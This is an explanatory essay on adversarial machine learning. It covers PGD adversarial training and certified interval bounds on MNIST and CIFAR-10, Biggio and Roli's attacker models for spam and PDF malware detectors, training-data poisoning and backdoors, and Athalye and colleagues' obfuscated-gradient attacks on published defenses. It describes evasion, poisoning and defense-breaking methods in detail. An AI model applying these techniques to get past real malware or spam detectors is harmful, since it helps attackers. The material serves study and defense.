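4. Hold δ fixed, compute the gradient of that loss with respect to θ, and update θ.

The notes use ten passes through the training digits, each with 600 updates. Ordinary training requires one gradient calculation per update, or 6,000 in total. Adversarial training requires 21 per update, or 126,000 in total, because each step of the attack also needs a gradient calculation.

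The notebook uses one short function for both training and testing. If the reader supplies an optimizer (the part of the program that changes θ), the function trains the network on the attacked digits. Otherwise it only counts mistakes. A student can replace PGD with another attack by changing one argument, so it is easy to try attacks that aren't in the notebook.

The code limits δ but does not check that x + δ is still a valid image. The attack can change a black background pixel from 0 to −0.1, a value no ordinary image file could store. The attacker in these experiments therefore has slightly more freedom than ε = 0.1 would allow with real images.

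### Errors on attacked digits

Kolter and Mądry trained the network twice, once normally and once adversarially. They measured each version's error on the unaltered test digits and its robust error, which is the share of test inputs it gets wrong under a stated attack. Here the attack was the same 20-step PGD.

| Training | Error on unaltered digits | Robust error at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.06% | 70.83% |
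| Adversarial | 0.85% | 2.83% |

Further ordinary training made the network slightly easier to attack. Between the first and last passes, its error fell from 3.1% to 1.1% on unaltered digits but rose from 67% to 71% on attacked ones. The adversarially trained network started more slowly, and after one pass it still misclassified 6.9% of unaltered digits and 17% of attacked ones.

The 2.83% is not comparable with the MNIST results from 2017, where each pixel could change by up to three times as much. Kolter and Mądry also warn readers not to expect adversarial training to improve accuracy on unaltered inputs. It did so here, but they call that improvement an artifact of MNIST.

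Kolter and Mądry describe the result as an apparent "resounding success" and then advise being "very very careful". A network trained against one attack will usually do well against that same attack, just as an ordinary network does well on data like its training data. So they tried other attacks. FGSM caused an error of 2.58%, less than PGD, as expected from a single step. Doubling the number of PGD steps to 40 raised the error only to 2.86%. They say most perturbations had already reached the edge of the allowed set, so extra steps could make little difference. With a random starting point, 40 steps gave 2.84%.

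Kolter and Mądry introduce another run as a more "fine-grained" attack with a smaller step size, but the code sets the step to 0.05, which is larger than the default of 0.01. Two steps of 0.05 are enough to take a pixel from its original value to the limit. The printed error is 2.84%, but the label beside it belongs to the previous 40-step run, so somebody may have edited the code after running it, and it is uncertain which step size produced the number. Zhang copied the line two years later, still with a step of 0.05 and the name "small_alpha". The mistake probably makes little difference for this network, since the other PGD results differ so little, but the run gives no good evidence about finer steps.

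All these tests follow the gradient of the same loss, so their agreement shows less than four independent attacks would. Kolter and Mądry say that they should still try other optimizers and several random restarts, and they raise the possibility that someone will invent a much better method of attack. At this stage, they write, "maybe" they are confident enough to put the model online and see whether anyone can break it. (They had in fact posted a different network, trained in roughly the same way.)

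Kolter and Mądry also consider attackers who are not bound by the L∞ limit. A developer who cares about several kinds of perturbation can train against all of them, and the two expect this to be easy for a few different measures of perturbation size. But the set that matters contains every image that a person would see as reasonably the same as the original. They call this set extremely hard to characterize and leave it for future work.

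To find out why adversarial training had worked, Kolter and Mądry plotted each network's loss around one test digit. One axis followed the sign of the gradient and the other a random pattern of signs. The ordinary network's loss climbed steeply within 0.1 of the digit, while the adversarially trained network's loss was nearly flat in both directions. They take this as a hint that the network is robust and doesn't just defeat gradient attacks by hiding the direction in which the loss rises. But the plot covers only two directions in a 784-dimensional space, and they acknowledge that the loss could still rise steeply in another.

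### Interval bounds

A certified bound would resolve this question because it is a proven limit on the error that any attack within Δ can cause. The training chapter uses interval bounds, which require the least computation of the tutorial's proof methods.

Take a single neuron that computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ and replaces a negative result with zero. Its inputs are x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.3, so its output is 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3. With ε = 0.1, x₁ can lie anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7 and x₂ from 0.2 to 0.4. To find the lowest possible result, take the low end of the input with a positive weight and the high end of the input with a negative weight, and do the reverse for the highest:

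lowest: 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.2

highest: 2 × 0.7 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.8

After the neuron replaces negative values with zero, its output lies between 0 and 0.8. Suppose the correct label's lead over the only wrong label is 0.6 minus this output. The lead is 0.3 on the original input but could be as low as −0.2 under attack, so there is no certificate. With ε = 0.05, the output lies between 0.05 and 0.55. The lead is then at least 0.05, so no perturbation of that size can change the label.

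With only one neuron, the interval is exact, and the input (0.7, 0.2) produces the lead of −0.2. In a larger network the intervals are too wide, as in Gu's example, and they grow quickly. In the one-neuron example, two input intervals of width 0.2 gave an output interval of width 1.0, because the absolute weights add up to 5. If the absolute weights into every neuron added up to 5, six layers could widen an interval by a factor of 5⁶, or about 15,600.

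The PGD-trained network had roughly this problem. At ε = 0.1, the interval calculation could not certify any test digits, so the certified bound on the error was 100%. Kolter and Mądry had to reduce ε below 0.001 to certify anything. At ε = 0.0001 they got a bound of 2.61%, but an ε that small is only about a fortieth of one step on the brightness scale of an ordinary image file. They note that nearly all relaxation-based proof methods have the same trouble with networks trained without regard to the bounds.

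### Training on the bound

The bounds become useful when training tries to improve them. The loss on an image depends only on the correct label's lead over each wrong label. If mⱼ is its lead over label j, then

loss = log(1 + the sum over wrong labels j of exp(−mⱼ))

The loss rises whenever a lead shrinks, so replacing every lead with the lowest value the intervals allow gives an upper bound on the loss under any attack within Δ. In the one-neuron example with ε = 0.1, the ordinary loss is log(1 + exp(−0.3)), or 0.55, and the upper bound is log(1 + exp(0.2)), or 0.80. For each batch, the program computes this bound without running an attack and changes θ to lower it.

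If training of this kind begins at ε = 0.1, the network learns to give all ten digits equal probability and never recovers. Kolter and Mądry therefore start at ε = 0, raise ε in stages over ten passes, and then train for another 15 passes at 0.1. The first pass at ε = 0.05 raised the error on unaltered digits from 2.3% to 16.2%, but it also brought the certified bound, which they measured at ε = 0.1 throughout, below 100% for the first time. They say they picked the schedule "rather randomly" and that some adjustment would give much better results.

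The resulting network is worse than the PGD-trained one on every test that uses actual inputs, but its guarantee is far stronger:

| Training | Unaltered digits | PGD, 40 steps | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against PGD | 0.85% | 2.86% | 100% |
| On interval bounds | 5.15% | 7.79% | 9.67% |

All figures are errors on the 10,000 test digits, with ε = 0.1 for the last two columns. For the network trained on interval bounds, the robust error is at least 7.79%, the error PGD causes, and at most 9.67%, the proven upper bound, which leaves only 188 digits undecided. For the PGD-trained network, the same calculations show only that the robust error is between 2.86% and 100%. It is probably near the bottom of that range, given how little the attacks differed, but the interval calculation can't prove it.

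Kolter and Mądry say that 9.67% will not "set any records", and Wong and Kolter (2017) had already trained a convolutional network with a certified error below 5.8% for the same data and the same ε. Kolter's research group later explained that work in a blog post (Locus Lab, 2019), which readers can also download as a notebook.

### CIFAR-10 in 2018 and 2026

The training chapter ends with a section on "leaving MNIST behind". Kolter and Mądry worry that readers will think robustness lowers accuracy by only a few percentage points, and they attribute much of their success to the choice of data. On CIFAR-10, with changes limited to 8/255 per color value, the best networks of 2018 had a robust error of 55% against known attacks, and the best certified error was above 70%. They write that robust models were "nowhere close" to matching ordinary ones on large problems.

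Researchers still use the same setting. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests entries with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and also records lower scores from other evaluations. In April 2026, its leading network labeled 73.71% of attacked photographs correctly, so its robust error was 26.29%, less than half the 2018 figure. The entry for Mądry and colleagues' 2017 method has a robust error of 55.96%, which is consistent with the number in the notes.

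Much of the improvement came with more data and larger networks. The leading network dates from 2024, and its developers added 300 million synthetic images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs. Each of the ten leading entries builds on a network trained with at least 20 million synthetic images.

Kolter and Mądry had also hoped for gains from new network designs, since researchers had developed the existing ones for ordinary training. The closest comparison on the leaderboard suggests a small gain from a new design. With 50 million synthetic images, a design intended for robustness scores 71.07%, while a standard design of the same nominal depth and width scores 70.69%.

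It is harder to tell from the leaderboard how much ordinary accuracy a network loses when it is made robust. The leading network labels 93.68% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 94.78% for RobustBench's ordinarily trained network (which gets 0% under attack). This small gap understates the loss, because the robust network is much larger and had far more training data. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design and finds a substantial loss of accuracy. Its ordinary reference network for CIFAR-10 labels 99.44% of unaltered photographs correctly.

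Smaller networks trained with little compute remain closer to the 2018 level. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026) reports 50.45% robust accuracy for ResNet18, a common small network, trained with a fast form of adversarial training. Without the paper's safeguard, the same method collapsed in about half of the runs. Slower training with a multi-step attack did better but used several times as much compute.

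Certified results on CIFAR-10 are much weaker. RobustBench ranks networks by accuracy under attack, so it is a poor guide to the best certified results, but it marks one entry from 2020 as verifiably robust. That network has a certified error of 67.76%. AutoAttack causes an error of 67.36%, so a tighter proof could lower the certified error by at most 0.4 percentage points. The network's main weakness is its ordinary accuracy, which is only 44.73% on unaltered photographs.

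## Biggio and Roli's tutorials and their model of the attacker

Seven weeks before Kolter and Mądry's tutorial, Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli taught adversarial robustness to computer security researchers. At the University of Cagliari in Italy, they had worked on spam filters and on detectors for malware (harmful programs such as viruses). People had been trying to get past such systems for years, and made money when they succeeded. According to SIGSAC's *Agenda* for the 2018 CCS security conference, the half-day "Wild Patterns" tutorial took place on the morning of Monday, October 15, the day before the main program.

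The abstract of Biggio and Roli's *Wild patterns* gives four aims: to introduce the fundamentals to the security community, show how to design a learning system for a task with an opponent, present ways of testing and defending such systems, and give examples from object recognition, biometrics, spam and malware. IAPR's *Adversarial Pattern Recognition*, which describes a 2016 tutorial for pattern recognition researchers, lists nearly the same aims in nearly the same words, so the plan was already at least two years old.

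Two other versions of the material are easy to find. One is a survey that Biggio and Roli put online in December 2017 and published in the journal *Pattern Recognition* in 2018. The other is a set of slides from a winter school in Trieste, where Biggio taught a version of the tutorial a month after CCS. In the survey, Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, arrange the field under three "golden rules":

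- Know your adversary. Write down what the attacker wants, knows and can do.
- Be proactive. Attack your own system before anyone else does.
- Protect yourself. Build in defenses, and keep watching for attacks that you did not foresee.

Sun Tzu supplies the mottoes for the first two rules, and the boxing film *Million Dollar Baby* supplies the third.

### Spam filters and the arms race

Biggio's *Wild Patterns* slides from Trieste start with two assumptions of ordinary machine learning, that the source of the data does not depend on the classifier and that any noise in the data is random. These assumptions are reasonable for a machine that sorts bank checks, but they fail for spam because spammers write their emails with the filter in mind. Biggio compares this difference to an old distinction in communication theory. Claude Shannon described a noisy channel by probabilities, so a very large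 number of errors was unlikely, while Richard Hamming planned for the worst possible errors up to a fixed number. Hamming's model fits an attacker confined to a perturbation set Δ.

The main example is a linear spam filter and an email that urges people to start 2007 "with a bang". The filter gives the word "start" a weight of +2 and "bang", "portfolio", "winner" and "year" +1 each. Words common in legitimate mail have negative weights, including "university" at −3 and "campus" at −4. A positive total means spam, and this email scores

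2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = +6

The spammer now misspells "start" and "bang" by replacing a letter with a digit. People can still read them, but the filter no longer recognizes them, so the email loses 3 points. Adding the word "campus" takes off another 4:

6 − 3 − 4 = −1

The filter lets the email through. Biggio's spammer didn't need the misspellings, since adding both "university" and "campus" would also give a score of −1. Those two words have the largest absolute weights on the list. Early attacks on linear filters changed such words first, which kept the number of changes small and the message readable.

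The obvious defense is to train filters with more even weights. If every word in the example had a weight of +1 or −1, the email would start at 5 and each change would lower the score by 1, so the spammer would need six changes instead of two. Researchers had tried rules of thumb for evening out the weights before 2010, and Biggio's group later derived a training penalty that does so systematically. An attacker who makes k changes to a list of words, each either present or absent, can lower the score by at most k times the largest absolute weight. The penalty should therefore apply to the largest absolute weight. Kolter and Mądry's linear classifier needed a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, because their attacker could change every pixel a little. Biggio and Roli report that the new penalty clearly outperformed the rules of thumb in spam filtering and malware detection.

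In about 2004, spammers also began putting their text inside pictures, which filters did not read. Biggio and Roli's laboratory responded with a plug-in for SpamAssassin, a widely used free filter, that extracted the text from pictures. It worked well until spammers obscured the text with speckle and broken letters, much as websites do in the puzzles that keep out automated visitors. The laboratory then released a second plug-in that checked for signs of this obscuring, such as fragmented characters and uneven backgrounds. Image spam later declined, but spammers moved on to other tricks.

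In what Biggio and Roli call a reactive arms race, the attacker studies the filter and finds a way around it, the designer studies the attack and patches the filter, and the attacker starts again. The designer learns about each attack only after it has worked. In a proactive arms race, the designer models a likely attacker, simulates the attack, measures the damage, and adds a countermeasure if the damage justifies one, all before releasing the system. Adversarial training automates this cycle by simulating an attack on every batch.

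However, a designer can only simulate attacks that somebody has thought of. Biggio and Roli use Donald Rumsfeld's phrase "unknown unknowns" for attacks nobody has foreseen, and call them the real threat in many security problems. They acknowledge that reacting quickly sometimes works better than trying to anticipate everything. A company can run decoy services to collect new spam and malware, retrain its classifier often, and have experts check the classifier's decisions.

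### The 2013 attack on PDF malware detectors

By 2010 researchers knew that linear filters were easy to evade, and some hoped that nonlinear ones would be safer. Early in 2013, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov published evidence that they were. They had built a detector for malicious PDF files using a support vector machine (SVM), a common type of classifier that can be linear or nonlinear. Their strongest attack got past the linear version half of the time, but succeeded for only 0.025% of malicious files against the nonlinear one. They admitted that they had no rigorous explanation, but suspected that the nonlinear version transformed its features in a way that was "mathematically hard to invert".

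Biggio and Roli recall reading this and wondering what would happen if someone designed the attack for the nonlinear classifier. Šrndić and Laskov's attack suited linear classifiers, so its failure against another kind proved little. The gradient of the classifier's score gives the direction in which the score changes fastest, whether the classifier is linear or not. If g(x) is the score of file x, with positive scores for malware, the attacker's problem is

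minimize over x′: g(x′), with the distance between x and x′ at most d_max

A nonlinear SVM of the type that Šrndić and Laskov used compares each new file x with stored training files xᵢ:

g(x) = b + the sum over i of αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ ‖x − xᵢ‖²)

Here yᵢ is +1 for malware and −1 for a harmless file, and training sets the constant b and the weights αᵢ. The number γ controls how quickly a stored file's influence fades with distance. Following the gradient downhill requires no inversion and moves the attacker's file away from nearby malware and toward nearby harmless files.

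Biggio, Roli and six colleagues, including Šrndić and Laskov, tested this attack in a paper later in 2013. According to Biggio's keynote lecture *Wild Patterns* (2025), they used 500 malicious PDF files from the Contagio malware collection and 500 harmless ones from the internet. They trained the target detector on 500 files and set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless files. The attacker could add keywords to a malicious file but not remove any. The experimenters gradually raised the number of additions allowed and measured the share of malware that got through at each limit. They tested both an attacker who knew the detector completely and one who had to train a substitute on 100 files and attack that instead.

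The attack evaded both nonlinear SVMs and neural networks. Files that fooled the substitute were very likely to fool the real detector too. Biggio and Roli describe this as the first experiment to show that adversarial examples transfer. The collection of a thousand files was small, but Šrndić and Laskov tested the gradient attack further in a 2014 case study and showed that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all.

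The 2013 paper also included an attack on a nonlinear SVM that distinguished handwritten threes from sevens. The attack changed the pixels of a three along the gradient so that the SVM classified it as a seven. It continued past a score of zero, where the classifier changes its answer, until the classifier was confident in the wrong one.

### Why 2014 is the wrong start date

Researchers were studying adversarial examples before 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues presented their results on deep networks at a conference. Many papers trace the field to that presentation, a mistake Biggio and Roli call the "primary misconception" about it. In 2004, Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues tricked linear spam filters and proposed retraining a classifier on simulated attacks, an early method similar to adversarial training. Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek attacked spam filters in 2005 by adding harmless words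 to spam. Tsutomu Matsumoto and colleagues had fooled fingerprint readers even earlier, using fake fingers made of a plastic-like material.

In 2006 Marco Barreno and colleagues asked whether machine learning could be secure. They classified attacks by whether the attacker altered the training data or only later inputs, and by the kind of harm done. Biggio and Roli based their model of the attacker on this taxonomy. In 2008 Blaine Nelson and colleagues showed that training a filter on spam containing ordinary words could make it block legitimate mail. NIPS held a workshop on machine learning and adversaries in 2007, and the annual AISec workshop on AI and security reached its tenth edition in 2017.

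Biggio and Roli have a stake in this history because it puts their own work before the famous paper, but the record mostly supports them. The 2013 paper used gradients, repeated steps with projection, and substitute models, all of which deep learning researchers later presented as new. Biggio and Roli thank Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the famous paper, for commenting on their survey's timeline of evasion attacks.

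One of Biggio's slides dates the first gradient-based adversarial examples to "one year before" the attacks on deep networks, but the gap was shorter, because Szegedy and colleagues had put their paper online in 2013. They also made their discovery independently and for a different purpose, which was to understand what deep networks had learned. They looked for the smallest change that would alter a network's answer, expecting the background or the shape of the object to change, and found changes that people could hardly see. This surprise was new, and it explains why their 2014 paper attracted so many researchers when a decade of work on spam had not.

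### Goal, knowledge and capability

A full threat model, in Biggio and Roli's scheme, describes the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. They divide the goal into three choices. The attacker first picks what to violate:

- Integrity. The attacker gets something past the system, which keeps working normally for everyone else.
- Availability. The attacker makes the system useless to its legitimate users, for example by causing so many errors that they give up on it.
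- Privacy. The attacker extracts confidential information about the model, its training data or its users.

An attack is also either targeted, if the attacker cares about particular inputs or users, or indiscriminate, if any will do. Finally, the attacker may want a specific error, as in the attack that got the pig classified as an airliner, or a generic one, meaning any wrong label, as in the attack that got it classified as a wombat.

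Most researchers call the airliner attack "targeted" because the attacker chose which wrong label the model would output. Biggio and Roli call it "error-specific" and use "targeted" to describe whose inputs the attacker wants misclassified.

Knowledge has four components, and different combinations give the usual white-, gray- and black-box cases:

| Case | Training data | Features | Learning algorithm | Parameters |
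|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Known | Known | Known | Known |
| Gray-box, substitute data | Similar data | Known | Known | Estimated |
| Gray-box, substitute algorithm | Similar data | Known | Guessed | Estimated |
| Black-box | Similar data | Partly known | Guessed | Estimated |

Features are the measurements the classifier uses as input, such as word counts or pixel values. In the gray-box cases, the attacker collects data from a similar source, perhaps asks the real classifier to label it, and trains a substitute classifier on it. The PDF attacker with 100 files worked this way.

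Biggio and Roli argue that even a black-box attacker knows something about the target. Someone attacking a classifier of animal photographs knows that it takes pixels as input and that its training data contained animals. Someone attacking a malware detector needs at least a rough idea of its features. If detection is based on what a program does when it runs, adding code that never runs won't change the detector's output, so the attacker will learn nothing from its replies.

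Biggio recommends that defenders follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system's security should not depend on unrealistic hopes of secrecy. The white-box case, in which the attacker knows everything about the system, shows the worst damage to expect, but he advises testing at several levels of attacker knowledge.

Capability covers the stage at which the attacker can interfere and what they can change there. The stage determines whether the attack is evasion or poisoning. The application limits the possible changes at either stage. Spam has to remain readable. Malware has to run and do its damage, so an attacker may be able to add instructions to a program but not remove them. A fake fingerprint is never a perfect copy. Attackers who poison data usually control only a small fraction of it.

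Combining goal and capability gives a table of attacks, which Biggio has updated over the years. The 2025 version contains these entries:

| | Integrity | Availability | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs at the time of use | Evasion | Sponge attacks | Copying the model, reconstructing training data, finding out who was in it |
| Training data | Backdoors, targeted poisoning | Indiscriminate poisoning, sponge poisoning | Poisoning that makes later leaks easier |

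In the 2018 slides, the table had empty cells for availability attacks at the time of use and privacy attacks through training data. *Machine Learning Security*, a university course lecture (Biggio, 2021), filled the first gap with sponge attacks, which make a model use far more energy than normal. By 2025 the other cell had an entry too. The empty cells had marked conceivable attacks before anyone in the field was discussing them, which is how a proactive designer would hope to use such a table.

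### Evasion and poisoning as optimization problems

Once a designer has described the attacker, they can find the best attack by solving a single optimization problem. The solution is the change that best serves the attacker's goal, given what the attacker knows, out of all the changes the attacker can make. If the attacker lacks the real model, the calculation uses the substitute.

For evasion with more than two labels, Biggio and Roli measure success by the highest-scoring wrong label's lead over the correct one:

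maximize over x′: (highest score of any wrong label at x′) − (score of the correct label at x′)

Robey and colleagues recommended the same quantity in 2023 as a replacement for the loss in adversarial training. To cause a specific error, the attacker instead maximizes the difference between the chosen label's score and the highest score of any other label. The size of the change may not exceed d_max, and every value must stay between a lower and an upper bound. Setting both bounds to a pixel's original value keeps that pixel unchanged, so an attacker can confine the change to a small area.

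The Cagliari group used this to attack the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot that had learned to recognize 28 objects. In one image, they changed only a patch on a bottle of laundry detergent, as if someone had put a sticker on it, and the system classified the bottle as a cup. They also tested a defense that rejects any input lying far from all the training examples. It helped against small perturbations but caused some extra errors on unaltered images. Under larger perturbations, the picture still looked nothing like a cup, but the network's internal representation of the detergent became indistinguishable from that of a real cup, so no rule based on that representation could tell the two apart.

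Poisoning is harder because the attacker chooses data before training and wants to cause errors after it. If P is the set of poisoned examples, the problem has two levels:

maximize over P: loss(θ\*, clean validation data)

where θ\* minimizes loss(θ, training data together with P)

The attacker chooses P first, and the training program then fits θ to it. This reverses the order of moves in the min-max problem.

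Biggio's *Wild Patterns* slides on poisoning return to the spam filter. The spammer sends emails that contain "university" and "campus" alongside the usual sales talk, and the filter's owner retrains it with these emails as examples of spam. This changes the two words' weights from −3 and −4 to +1 each. Together they now add 2 to the spam score of an honest email from a university instead of subtracting 7, so the filter may block it. In an experiment from 2012, a single well-chosen training point raised an SVM's error from 2.2% to 3.9%.

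Finding that point by brute force would require retraining the classifier for every candidate. The 2012 attack avoids this for SVMs. The trained parameters θ\* satisfy a known set of equations, which the attacker can use to calculate how θ\* will shift when the poisoned point moves slightly. This gives the attacker a gradient to follow. For deep networks, the calculation requires too much computation and is too unstable, so the group later developed a method that gets the gradient by running the training procedure backward.

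Biggio and Roli mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and began posting racist messages within 16 hours, as a sign that poisoning happens outside laboratories. The survey treats Tay as a clear case of poisoning, but Biggio's slide is more careful, with the title "A Deliberate Poisoning Attack?"

A poisoned training point usually has to differ from the rest of the data to do much harm, and defenses against poisoning rely on this. A designer can remove suspicious points before training or use a learning method that gives them little influence. TRIM, a regression method that Biggio helped develop, repeatedly keeps only the points closest to its current fit. On a set of loan data, the resulting model's error was within 1% of the error without poisoning.

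### Curves of error against attack strength

The 2017 results for CIFAR-10 show why one test is not enough to choose between two classifiers. The ordinarily trained network was better on unaltered photographs and far worse under PGD, so the two networks' accuracies must cross at some attack strength in between. Biggio and Roli recommend measuring the whole security evaluation curve, which plots a classifier's accuracy or error against the strength of the attack. Strength can mean the size of the perturbation, the number of words changed in an email, or the share of training data the attacker has poisoned.

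They prefer this to the measure that Szegedy and colleagues made popular, the smallest perturbation that changes a classifier's answer. They consider it another misconception that adversarial perturbations should be as small as possible. Finding the smallest one is useful for studying how sensitive a network is, but a real attacker who can change ten words has no reason to stop at three, and an input that only just crosses the decision boundary may fail against a slightly different model.

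The average size of the smallest perturbation that fools a classifier can also mislead. Suppose that fooling classifier A takes a change of size 2 on every image, while fooling classifier B takes a change of 0.5 on half of the images and 3.5 on the other half. The average is 2 for both. But an attacker limited to changes of size 1 never fools A and fools B half of the time, while an attacker limited to size 3 always fools A and still fools B only half of the time. The smallest perturbations for the individual images don't have this problem, because counting how many fall below each limit gives the same curve.

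In the 2021 lecture, Biggio condenses the curve into a "security value", the mean accuracy over the attack strengths tested, and a rating of low, medium or high. Because the value is an average, the ranking of A and B depends on which strengths the tester picks. If neither makes mistakes on unaltered images, testing at sizes 0 and 1 gives A a value of 100% and B 75%, while testing at sizes 0 and 3 gives A 50% and B 75%. The value therefore means little unless the tester has a reason for picking those strengths.

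### The attacker model compared with Δ

Kolter and Mądry's Δ covers one part of Biggio and Roli's model, the changes that an attacker can make to an input at the time of use. The other parts are implicit in the min-max problem, which assumes an attacker who wants any kind of error on any input, knows all the parameters and does not alter the training data. Kolter and Mądry discussed poisoning and black-box attacks in their lecture, but the formula does not include them. A network with an excellent certified bound could still contain a backdoor or reveal whose photographs were in its training data.

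Δ can be any set, so in principle it could include only changes that keep malware running. In practice, this constraint is hard to enforce. For pixels, PGD's projection only has to clip numbers, but no similar operation turns a broken program back into a working one that does the same thing. Attacks on malware detectors therefore use only changes designed to preserve the program's behavior, such as adding bytes that it never uses.

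Biggio and Roli's model works as a questionnaire that different researchers can fill in differently. If two groups test malware detectors against different attackers, nobody can rank their results. A fixed limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, by contrast, made the RobustBench leaderboard possible. Biggio and Roli's model also doesn't include a method for training a classifier, while the min-max problem leads directly to one.

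Neither approach estimates how likely each attacker is, or how hard an attack is compared with other ways of doing the same harm. Biggio raised this with students in Trieste by presenting an argument Gilmer and colleagues had made four months earlier, that researchers had no compelling case of an attacker who needs invisible changes. His partial answer was that a subtle attack may go unnoticed for longer, so the attacker can keep using it. But he agreed that many security applications do not require small perturbations. He also taught that researchers should ask when an adversarial example is a better option for the attacker than attacking something outside the machine learning component. An audience that has to protect a particular system needs to choose Δ first, a step Kolter and Mądry put aside.

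### The 2025 keynote and the open course

Biggio's keynote on October 20, 2025, at the RAID security conference in Australia was subtitled "Twenty Years of Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning Security". The slides still included the email whose score drops from +6 to −1, the PDF experiment, and the complaint about 2014. The part on the second decade, 2014 to 2024, dealt largely with faulty tests of defenses and two tools for catching them, Indicators of Attack Failure and AttackBench.

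The keynote also covered newer results from security applications. Biggio's group attacked detectors of Windows malware by inserting sections of harmless programs into malicious ones, choosing the sections using only the detector's outputs. The altered files also evaded some commercial antivirus products. For defense, the group worked on ModSecurity, a firewall that protects websites from attacks such as SQL injection. Adding machine learning to its standard rules raised the share of these attacks it detected from 60% to over 95%, with very few false alarms. Training the model to resist altered attacks then raised the share of those it detected from 40% to over 90%.

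These gains are much larger than the usual ones on photographs. Biggio suggested that hardening a model may help on its own where inputs have few dimensions and attackers have little freedom, and the firewall is probably such a case. He was less optimistic overall, seeing "still small progress after 20+ years", partly because reliable testing is difficult. He also contrasted the field's clearly stated toy problems with language model security, where attacks are more realistic but success is harder to define.

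Biggio and Roli have also extended the tutorial into university teaching. Roli used it as a reading for DeepLearn's winter school course *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), which presented the subject as a game between an attacker and a classifier with different levels of information about each other. Biggio teaches a full course, *Machine Learning Security* (2024), at the University of Cagliari and posts the material online. Its page lists five hours of classes a week, and students learn to analyze attacks and test models in Python.

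The course has one lecture on threat modeling, then one each on evasion, poisoning and privacy. The reading list in the code repository for the University of Cagliari's *Machine Learning Security* (2024) has eleven papers: six on evasion and its testing, three on poisoning and two on privacy. Szegedy and colleagues' paper comes first, followed by the 2013 evasion paper. None of the lecture or reading titles for 2024–25 mentions language models.

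## How testing against adapted attacks came to be taught

In their online notes, Kolter and Mądry follow one PGD attack with several others before they consider trusting a network. Many defenses published at the time had weaker tests and soon failed. Those failures led to a stricter rule that a defense should be tested with an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of that defense.

The rule is at the center of *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, a talk the Google researcher Nicholas Carlini gave at USENIX Security in 2019. His slides show a short program that trains a network, measures its accuracy on test images and prints "State-of-the-art" if the accuracy is above 96%. To measure robustness, Carlini changes only the test images, replacing them with A(test images, model), where A is an attack. The result then depends on the attack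 as well as the network, so a weak enough attack will make an unprotected network look robust.

### Obfuscated gradients

Some defenses make gradient attacks fail although the adversarial examples are still there. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, gave this property its name. A classifier with a single input shows how it works. Suppose the classifier takes a brightness x between 0 and 1 and rounds it down to the nearest tenth:

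g(x) = (10x rounded down to a whole number) / 10

The classifier outputs "dark" if g(x) is below 0.5 and "bright" otherwise. The input x is 0.47, so g(x) is 0.4 and the output is "dark". The attacker may change x by up to 0.05.

The graph of g is a staircase. It is flat at 0.47, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays there however many steps it takes. The classifier's answer changes to "bright" at 0.50, which is within the attacker's limit, but a tester who relied on PGD would miss this and report that the classifier had withstood the attack.

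An attacker who suspects a staircase can measure the slope over a wider span:

(g(0.52) − g(0.42)) / 0.10 = (0.5 − 0.4) / 0.10 = 1

The slope is positive, so increasing x raises g. Another method is to use the real g to get the classifier's answer but calculate the gradient as if g(x) were x, which has a slope of 1 everywhere. Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. PGD then reaches 0.50 in three steps of 0.01. Even guessing would work here, since the classifier gives the wrong answer from 0.50 to 0.52, which is a fifth of the allowed range.

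They found three kinds of obfuscated gradients and a way around each:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, either because the defense contains a step such as rounding or because of numerical errors. BPDA replaces the troublesome step with a smooth one when calculating the gradient.
- Stochastic gradients change from one calculation to the next because the defense makes random choices. The attacker averages the gradient over many of these choices, a method called expectation over transformation.
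- Vanishing or exploding gradients become uselessly small or large, often because the defense runs its input through a network again and again. The attacker can use BPDA here too, or search only among inputs that the repeated processing would leave unchanged.

### The nine defenses from ICLR 2018

To find out how common the problem was, Athalye and colleagues examined every defense paper accepted to the 2018 ICLR machine learning conference, a large one in the field, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. There were nine. They left out two defenses with proofs and one that claimed only black-box robustness. For each defense, they kept to the threat model its designers had chosen.

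Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. One of the six was a method for detecting adversarial examples, and its designers said they had not intended it as a defense. Kolter's 2018 lecture slide about nine broken defenses probably refers to this study, although two of the nine withstood the attacks.

Thermometer encoding, whose designers included Goodfellow, works much like the staircase. It turns each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and a small change in brightness often leaves the row unchanged. The designers wrote a special attack for these rows and trained a CIFAR-10 network against it. When the attack could change each brightness value by up to 0.031, or about 8/255, the network kept 80% accuracy.

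In the original tests of thermometer encoding, adversarial examples made for a different network lowered accuracy to 67%, further than the attack that used full knowledge of the network. This was a warning sign, because an attacker who knows everything about a network should never do worse than one who knows nothing about it. The network had been trained against a weak attack and had learned to resist little else. Using BPDA, Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without thermometer encoding.

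Another defense randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its designers' strongest attack left it 32.8% accurate. They dismissed a stronger attack, which would cover more of the random choices, as computationally impossible, but averaging the gradient over those choices brought accuracy to 0%. PixelDefend cleaned up images using a model of what ordinary images look like, and its accuracy fell from a claimed 46% to 9%. The attack on Defense-GAN, which redrew handwritten digits before classifying them, was the partial success, working 45% of the time.

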